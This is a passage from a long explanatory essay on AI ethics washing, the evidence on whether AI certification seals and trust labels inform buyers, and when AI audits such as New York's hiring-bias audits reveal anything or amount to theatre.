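| Independence | Other units can't interfere with its work, and there are limits on when the company can dismiss its members. |
| Openness | Staff can report problems confidentially and criticise the company in public. Someone outside the office assesses its performance. |

An ethics office can have power and still serve ethics washing. It may be too small for the company it oversees, or the company may skip its reviews when a deadline is close. Executives may also co-opt it. Biddle and colleagues imagine an office that makes sure research subjects give informed consent while it helps cover up misconduct elsewhere.

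They think a company that advertises its ethics owes critics an answer, so a refusal to reply is a reason to suspect washing, though not proof. They also treat detailed, favourable information as good reason to believe an office is real, but that depends on the kind of information. A company that can afford a symbolic office can also afford someone to write thoughtful replies, whereas a list of projects the office has stopped is harder to invent. Even a strict office may have few refusals to report, because developers who know it is strict may drop their worst ideas before submitting them.

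Companies rarely have a strong motive to give an ethics office this much power. Biddle and colleagues think companies need pressure from customers, governments or people they can't easily replace. Google's staff, who are hard to replace, brought down the council, and their earlier protests had led Google to drop a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video.

### Replies to the critics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that ethics washing is common but worries about the backlash. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), she uses "ethics bashing" to describe how critics have come to treat ethics itself as trivial and reduce moral philosophy to corporate ethics boards and self-regulation schemes. This view is hard to hold consistently, because someone who says that a company's ethics board is a sham usually thinks the company ought to behave better, which is an ethical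 judgement.

Harcourt's *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (March 2026) compares ethics washing to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he thinks that condemning AI can also whitewash the people who condemn it, which he calls "us-washing". He recalls a notice taped to a station cash register that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that people who had already made smiles a tool for satisfying customers should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that "commiserate" with the bereaved. He holds consumers responsible as well as producers.

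The warning against treating AI as the only culprit is fair, but it doesn't answer the charge of ethics washing against any particular company. Responsibility can be shared without being equal, and people who enjoy chatting to a machine did not decide how much power its maker's ethics office should have. A company accused of ethics washing might welcome the claim that everyone is to blame, because it makes the company's own share look smaller.

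The most serious objection is that some versions of the charge can't be refuted. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) calls it "ridiculous" to assume that "techno-capitalists" have a legitimate interest in ethics. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argues that until artificial general intelligence exists, work on fairness and on aligning AI with human values "cannot be anything more than cargo cult ethics and ethics washing". If every good act counts as cover, even a company's decision to turn down a profitable deal is just publicity. The accusation would then apply equally to the most and least careful companies, so it wouldn't help the public choose between them.

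Critics can avoid this by making a claim about what companies usually do. One example, from the Biopolitical Philosophy post, is that companies typically hire ethicists to approve projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits. Google's refusal of the lending project is a counterexample, though one case can't refute a claim about what is typical. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars, and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics, which is some evidence against a blanket accusation.

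### Washing or weak effort

A sincere company can also fall short of its claims. Berjon uses the word "ethicswishing" for well-meant failure of this kind. The definition used by Biddle and colleagues can't separate it from deliberate pretence, because the gap between claim and conduct may be the same size in both. What the company does about the gap is more informative:

| Situation | Suggests washing | Suggests sincere but weak effort |
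|---|---|---|
| Someone shows the company that its ethics office isn't working | It keeps advertising the office as before | It repairs the office or tones down its claims |
| The office's advice would cost money or delay a launch | It follows the advice only when doing so is cheap | It accepts the cost in some cases, if not in all |
| A government proposes to make the company's own principles binding | It lobbies against the whole idea | It supports the idea or objects to particular clauses |
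| The company's AI work doubles | Publicity about ethics grows and the office doesn't | The office grows, though too slowly |

No single row is decisive. A company may oppose a law because it is badly drafted, and a business in trouble may cut its ethics staff along with other employees. The first row is probably the best test of sincerity, because toning down a claim is much easier than rebuilding an office.

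Outsiders can follow a company's advertising and some of its lobbying, but most of the other evidence is inside the company. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. A company that wants the public to believe in its ethics office could release its staff from such agreements, which would be much riskier if the office were a sham.

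## Do certification seals help people tell good AI products from bad ones?

A certification seal adds an outsider's endorsement to a company's own claims, such as advertisements for its ethics office. The seal helps people choose only if they notice it and act on it, and if it is harder to get for bad products than for good ones. Most research on AI seals is about how people react to them. The best evidence on which applicants get seals comes from an older market, in which websites bought them to show that they respected privacy.

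### How people react to an AI seal

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302 in Switzerland. A label increased survey respondents' trust in AI and willingness to use it, and the increase was larger when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that a label can ease worries about privacy but does less to ease worries about how well a model performs, which is often what a buyer most needs to know.

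The largest effects come from three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026). In the first two, participants imagined applying to a company whose AI system, MyJob, would decide whether to interview them. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with an explanatory note, and others saw no label. A more detailed version listed the seven requirements of the EU expert group on which Metzinger sat. The table shows how many points each label added on a seven-point scale, compared with no label.

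| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | (same people) | Detailed | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The three experiments found effects in the same direction, but the sizes varied. The second repeated the first with the same simple label and found an effect about twice as large. Both recruited people through social media and personal messages. The third used a sample that roughly represented the UK population, so it is probably the best guide. Its effect on trust in competence was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is still substantial. The effect was much the same for systems that screened job applicants and systems that recommended music, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found that the stakes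 mattered.

The third experiment also tested how a label on one product affects its rivals. Participants who had seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 0.30 points lower for competence, and were less inclined to use it, than participants who had seen no labels. The researchers told everyone that the unlabelled system had no certificate, which shoppers usually have to notice for themselves. Suspicion of unlabelled products is sensible if the scheme is strict, but if it is lax, honest companies that didn't apply lose customers for no good reason.

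Another study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in AI, although it rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to give a financial adviser to invest. For three groups, the adviser was an AI system called FinBot. One group learned nothing about its quality, another read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified it, and the third read that a mathematical proof had shown it to work correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

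| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The certificate did not raise stated trust or change the median investment. Only the proof changed the median, and this is weak evidence of an effect, because differences in average investment as large as those between the three versions of FinBot would arise by chance more than half the time. People who read about the proof did feel that they understood FinBot better than people who had read nothing about its quality (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). Tausch and colleagues then randomly told participants either that their money had grown by 10% a year or that it had shrunk by 3% a year, and this news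 affected trust far more than any certificate had.

### Why the studies disagree

Wischnewski and colleagues explained their result by a "tipping point", an idea that Tausch and colleagues trace to a 2020 paper by Adam and co-authors. On this view, a label raises trust in a product that people doubt, but doesn't raise it further once they trust the product enough. Seals would then raise trust most in products that people distrust, including both bad products and good ones that nobody has heard of.

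The idea is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why these studies got different results. Without a label, trust in FinBot was just over halfway up the scale, as was trust in the competence of the systems in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment. A label raised trust in those systems but not in FinBot. The questionnaires differed, so the comparison is rough.

The description of the label may matter more. In the third experiment, De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had checked the product against criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that TÜV had checked FinBot's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. The same caveat applies to many real certificates. If the caveat removed the seal's effect on trust, then seals raise trust mainly when nobody explains their limits. An experiment that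 varied only the caveat could settle this.

### When the quality of the product varies too

Scharowski, de Almeida, Tausch and their colleagues all asked about products that existed only as descriptions, so they couldn't apply Jacovi and colleagues' test, which requires changing a product's quality. Two experiments published in 2026 varied both the quality and the label.

In one study, by Wischnewski and three co-authors, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, average trust before use was 3.53 with a certificate and 3.19 without. After use, trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. But an unreliable system fell further short of people's expectations if it had a certificate, which lowered their trust in it.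 People can therefore correct for a misleading seal if they see how well the system performs, which users of a medical app often don't.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy label instead of a seal. They paid 330 people for correct answers to 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could answer each question themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw each system's accuracy score. Every good system had a high score, but so did one in three of the bad ones, as happens when a product does well on a benchmark but badly in use.

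| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that any one system is good | Chance that it is good if its score is high | Extra correct answers per ten questions when people saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | 0.3 (not significant) |

People delegated about as often with scores as without, but they chose bad systems less often. By contrast, the paid badge in the invented example of the two medical apps increased reliance on both the good app and the bad one.

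The scores were least useful in the worst market, where nine in ten systems were bad. Even among high-scoring systems, three in four were bad. Anyone who delegated to a high-scoring system would have been correct about a third of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Yet across the groups with and without scores, people delegated about a third of their decisions in that market. Accurate information reduced misplaced trust, but people remained reluctant to delegate even when they could tell which system was good. When Erlei and colleagues gave 30 people in that market enough information to identify the good system with certainty, those people delegated only 58% of their decisions.

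These scores could also mark a system as poor, which a seal can't do. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people a smart fridge and a voice assistant with labels grading their privacy and security as low, intermediate or high. Trust rose with the grade, but people trusted unlabelled products about as much as those graded intermediate. A company with a low grade would therefore do better to show no label, so low grades would tend to disappear from a voluntary scheme. Compulsory grades avoid this. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants and improved hygiene.

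### How a seal can attract the wrong applicants

Economists treat a seal as a signal of quality. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, states when such a signal is informative. A seal should raise a rational consumer's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

The high scores in Erlei and colleagues' experiment easily meet this condition, because every good system had one and only a third of the bad systems did.

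A lax certification scheme can fail to help people tell good AI products from bad ones because of adverse selection. A famous company gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious company may gain a lot. If the scheme rejects few applicants, the dubious company has more reason to apply than the famous one, and the seal can become more common among bad companies than good ones.

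In theory, customers should notice this and ignore the seal, and companies should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that customers may learn too slowly, and some may never learn. A scheme that starts with reputable members acquires a good name, and worse companies can profit from that name for years.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of website privacy seals in the 2000s, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its logo. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe relied mainly on their own assessments of their practices. Because it collected a fee only when it issued a certificate, it had little short-term reason to be strict.

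Edelman compared its member list with data on about half a million popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
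| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Other sites | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so an untrustworthy site was 2.24 times as likely to have the seal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a reader should make of that. Suppose someone thinks an unfamiliar site has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy, and then notices the seal:

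1. Before the reader sees the seal, the odds that the site is untrustworthy are 1 to 9.
2. The seal is 2.24 times as common among untrustworthy sites, so the odds become 2.24 to 9.
3. The chance that the site is untrustworthy is now 2.24 ÷ (2.24 + 9), or about 20%.

A reader who is 90% confident in a site should be only 80% confident after seeing the seal. Most certified sites were still fine (about 95% passed SiteAdvisor's tests), but sites without the seal were safer on average. Customers who took the seal as reassurance were therefore wrong, and the suspicion of unlabelled products that de Almeida and colleagues observed would have been backwards here too.

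The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Across TRUSTe's whole membership, the untrustworthy share rose from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, as one would expect if customers learn slowly. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so this trend depends on the assumption that their behavior had not changed.

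A rival seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, did better. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites this could be chance. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles customers' complaints, and have a satisfactory record with it. But reviews were slow, the scheme had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed to new applicants.

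### TRUSTe's reply and the later settlement

Edelman first published the findings in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) rejected them in a blog post that September. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while an accreditation programme like its own would err the other way. It also said that two of four certified sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme and that a third had appeared on its member list by mistake.

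In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that one of the departed sites, Maxmoolah, had held the seal for at least 13 months. When SiteAdvisor gave Maxmoolah an email address, the address received 485 messages a week. Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason to examine the choice of data closely.

TRUSTe's refusal rate doesn't refute the main finding, because a scheme can reject 12% of applicants and still attract a worse group than the sites that never apply. SiteAdvisor's strictness could explain the difference only if it was harsher on certified sites than on others, and the check on sites with downloads and forms makes that less likely.

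A better defence is that the seal covered whether sites followed their published privacy policies, not how much email they sent or what their software did. Edelman acknowledged that a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify, but argued that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. If so, the seal could be accurate about privacy policies and still mislead most of the people who relied on it. TRUSTe told users in its terms and conditions not to rely on its certifications.

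In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked certified companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC did not allege that certified sites were worse than others, so the case doesn't confirm Edelman's result. But it suggests that a site could keep its seal for years without anyone checking whether it still deserved it.

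*Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, a theoretical paper, shows why a certifier that cares about its reputation may still not be strict. A reputation for accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away bad ones, who also pay fees, so a certifier with no competitors may earn most by being only moderately accurate. Competition helps if each seller applies to a single certifier, but it can make the problem worse if sellers collect several seals.

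### Which AI marks people meet in 2026

No AI seal has the standing of an organic or Fairtrade label. De Almeida and colleagues write that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has begun to develop an AI trust label, but that no official label is accepted internationally. The certificate in the FinBot experiment was fictional. Tausch and colleagues used the name of a real TÜV laboratory, which was not yet certifying AI systems. The experiments therefore show how people react to a label that someone has just explained to them, not to one they have seen for years on both good and bad products.

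Existing marks are narrower. A notice that AI made a picture, for instance, doesn't indicate quality. The best-known certificate for AI companies is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that two international bodies published in 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that govern its AI work. Outside firms audit companies against the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

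ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no limit on how often it may give dangerous advice. A company could keep excellent records of its chatbot's errors and still sell a chatbot that makes many of them. If well-run companies tend to build better models, the certificate is indirect evidence about the product, but someone would have to measure how strong that tendency is. Edelman's method would work here too, by comparing the error rates of products from certified and uncertified companies. Until someone does this, a buyer can reasonably take the certificate as evidence that the company has procedures, but needs other evidence that the chatbot is accurate.

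Certifying the product itself comes closer to telling buyers what they want to know. The strictest form is the mathematical proof in the FinBot experiment. Such a proof could establish, for example, that a cautious client will never receive a high-risk portfolio, whatever else the client enters. An adviser without that property can't pass, so the proof is as reliable as a signal can be, but only for that property. Yet people trusted the verified FinBot no more than the one they knew nothing about. Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants understood verification seals the least of the seals they saw, but wanted verification the most.

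Companies can also award labels to themselves. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, were divided about this. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label", while another valued being able to look at the certification rules and check the system personally. Few members of the public could do that. If nobody checks the system and there is no penalty for lying, a bad company can display a self-awarded label as easily as a good one.

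The EU's AI Act provides for a CE mark on high-risk AI systems, the same mark manufacturers use to declare that toys and electrical goods meet EU rules. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. A company that marks a non-compliant system risks a fine, so the mark can still be a useful signal if regulators check often enough to make that risk real. But the mark is aimed at the employers and banks that buy these systems, and a job applicant rejected by one may never see it.

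## When does an AI audit reveal something, and when is it theatre?

In an audit, someone compares a product or an organisation with a standard and reports the result. Many seals depend on audits, and companies also publish audits to win trust directly. Like a seal, a clean report is informative only if a worse company would have been less likely to get one. Audit theatre looks like scrutiny but could hardly have produced a bad result.

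### What an audit needs

Suppose an employer thinks a hiring tool is as likely to be fair as unfair. A strict auditor would pass 95% of fair tools and 20% of unfair ones, so if the tool passes, the employer can be about 83% confident that it is fair. A lax auditor would pass 95% of fair tools and 90% of unfair ones, so a pass would raise the employer's confidence only from 50% to 51%, even though the two reports might look identical.

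How much an audit can tell the public depends mainly on four conditions:

1. There is a standard that the system could fail.
2. The auditor has access to the evidence that would show a failure, such as the system itself or a fair sample of its decisions.
3. The auditor can report a failure without losing income or future work.
4. A failure has consequences. The company must at least publish it, and preferably repair or withdraw the system.

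The fourth condition matters for information as well as enforcement. If a company can quietly drop a bad report, the public sees only the good ones and learns little from them, even if the auditor is honest.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how audits can lose their value without anyone cheating. Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it, and organisations learned to produce the records auditors wanted. Power argued that such audits often gave people more comfort than knowledge. The word "ritual" suits an audit in which everyone follows the procedure sincerely and nobody asks what it could detect.

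### How a New York bias audit works

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

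The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In an invented example, 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 84 of the women.

1. The selection rate for men is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.50.
2. The selection rate for women is 84 ÷ 200 = 0.42.
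3. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

The tool's published impact ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But the ratio leaves out applicants who did not state their sex, and including them could change the result. Suppose there were another 50 such applicants, all women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 84 ÷ 250 = 0.336 and the impact ratio only 0.67. If it advanced them all, women would have done better than men.

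In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the worst case, which unrealistically puts every unknown applicant in the same group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

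Some tools score candidates instead of selecting or rejecting them. For these, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, and an employer with many applicants may interview only the top 5%. A tool could place half of the men and half of the women above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1, and still fill the top 5% with men.

### A test with no pass mark

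Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool that does badly. The published ratios can still be informative. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, so auditors do sometimes report unwelcome results. Candidates were supposed to use this information, and employers were supposed to move to fairer tools to protect their reputations, but that can work only if candidates find the audits.

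Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. None of the reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, found 19 audits, five of them from software vendors that the law doesn't cover.

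An employer that publishes no audit may still be complying with the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

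Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said it didn't. The researchers call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Employers also have a reason to keep a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a case. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

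Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule. One would expect this if employers held back bad results, though it doesn't prove that they did. The figure looks much better than Gerchick and colleagues' partly because it counts single ratios, and one report can contain dozens. Even if each of these audits is accurate, the published set could still mislead, much as adverse selection can make certified websites worse than uncertified ones.

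### What the auditors could see

Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, which hold much of the data an auditor needs. The law puts duties only on the employer, so the auditor has to persuade the vendor to cooperate. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists, some of whom said that vendors resisted or that confidentiality agreements got in the way. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another had a client that had no record of its applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is.

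If there are too few records of real applicants, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In a large enough sample, random scores will be about the same for every group, so the result would not change if someone replaced the tool with a badly biased one, as in Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. Such an audit is theatre even if the auditor did every calculation correctly. These audits were not typical, since 75% of the reports used records of real applicants and only 16% used test data of any kind.

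The rules let auditors pool real records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits that different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted for tools made by HireVue, a hiring software vendor. Legitimate pooling may explain this, but a candidate at JetBlue can't tell from such an audit how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants.

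The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Early on, some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, on the theory that this was independent enough. Several interviewees also sold advice, and they disagreed about whether an auditor should. US law forbids firms that audit public companies' accounts from selling those clients certain other services.

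One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards, sometimes when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor announced a failure. It may have failed some tools in reports that its clients never published.

The audits were of some use to the companies that paid for them. One auditor said that clients who got bad results went through something like the stages of grief, starting with "we must have given you the wrong data" and ending in acceptance. Another company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law. A client can therefore learn from an audit that gives the public almost no information.

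### HireVue's 2021 audit

HireVue used an audit in its publicity before New York passed its law. In January 2021 it announced that an outside firm, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, had examined its software, and it quoted the firm's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it dealt with only one use. It did not cover the products that critics had attacked, such as those that analysed candidates' faces. When HireVue announced the audit, it also said it had stopped using facial analysis.

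The auditor may have done careful work on the use it examined. But if Engler is right about the scope, readers of the announcement would apply the conclusion to products nobody had audited. A company can avoid this by stating, as prominently as the result, what the auditor did not examine.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and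 found at least 17 potential cases.

These are possible violations, not rulings, and several may belong to the same company. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their article appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

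The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. On one call, the operator advised the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

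DLA Piper expected tougher enforcement in 2026. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, which suggests that little had visibly changed. New York City has meanwhile ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (*Local Law 25 of 2026*). Connecticut based part of a new law on the city's bias audit law but left out the audits. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants and staff about the tools they use, and courts may consider any anti-bias testing when they hear discrimination claims.

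### The accusations against Delve

New York's audits at least involved a calculation that outsiders could examine. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver alleged that a start-up named Delve had given clients audits with little substance. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which reached a valuation of $300 million. It sold AI software that it said would speed up compliance work, such as preparing for SOC 2, a report in which an outside accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data.

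The main allegations, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, are that Delve generated identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and passed certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. DeepDelver cited a leaked spreadsheet of what were allegedly hundreds of draft reports.

Delve denies the allegations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. In a statement that Infinity Compliance reproduces, Delve says, "We have never signed an audit report." It says independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certificates.

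No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations by early December 2026. The start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, and Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, gave a breakdown of trust as the reason. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed the split. Several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, said they were moving to Delve's rivals. None of this proves fraud, because investors and customers may cut ties with a company simply to escape bad publicity.

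The similarity of the reports is weak evidence too, since honest auditors also use templates. It would be stronger evidence if the drafts contained conclusions before any auditor had seen the client's evidence, or if no client had ever received a critical finding. If Delve's reply is accurate, Delve did not certify anyone itself, but the reply doesn't show how carefully the auditors checked what Delve's software gave them.

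### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as New York's employers do. Gujarat already had rules against abuse. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

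These rules did not work well. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so auditors were probably not taking all of them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a reformed audit system for two years, while the rest kept the ordinary one.

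| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Did the fee depend on the auditor's accuracy? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate to 52,500 for the most accurate |
| Repeat measurements during the audits | None | Unannounced visits to check 20% of readings |

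Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited plants in the ordinary system, so that Duflo and colleagues could compare the accuracy of audits in the two groups.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a plant's pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. The reform reduced false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

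About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues think that plants cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The threat of punishment was credible because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the experiment. It kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

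The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe from the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, even a randomly assigned auditor has a reason to skip it.

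The regulator made random assignment the rule in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that the regulator also adopted fees set in advance.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is the same wherever a company picks and pays its auditor, so random assignment and a central fund are the easiest parts to copy. A city could charge employers a fixed fee and choose the auditor itself, but it would first need a list of competent auditors. Gujarat had certified teams with set qualifications, whereas Groves and colleagues found that New York's auditors could not agree on what an auditor was. Random assignment from an unvetted list could give an employer an honest but incompetent auditor.

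Backchecks are harder to copy because they need a measurement that two people can repeat and expect to agree on. Auditors have calculated even the impact ratio, which is simple arithmetic, in different ways because they disagreed about which groups to compare. Gerchick and colleagues found that 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because the most selected group is always the denominator. A backcheck would therefore sometimes penalise an honest difference of interpretation. The city would have to settle in advance which groups to compare and how to treat applicants whose race or sex is unknown.

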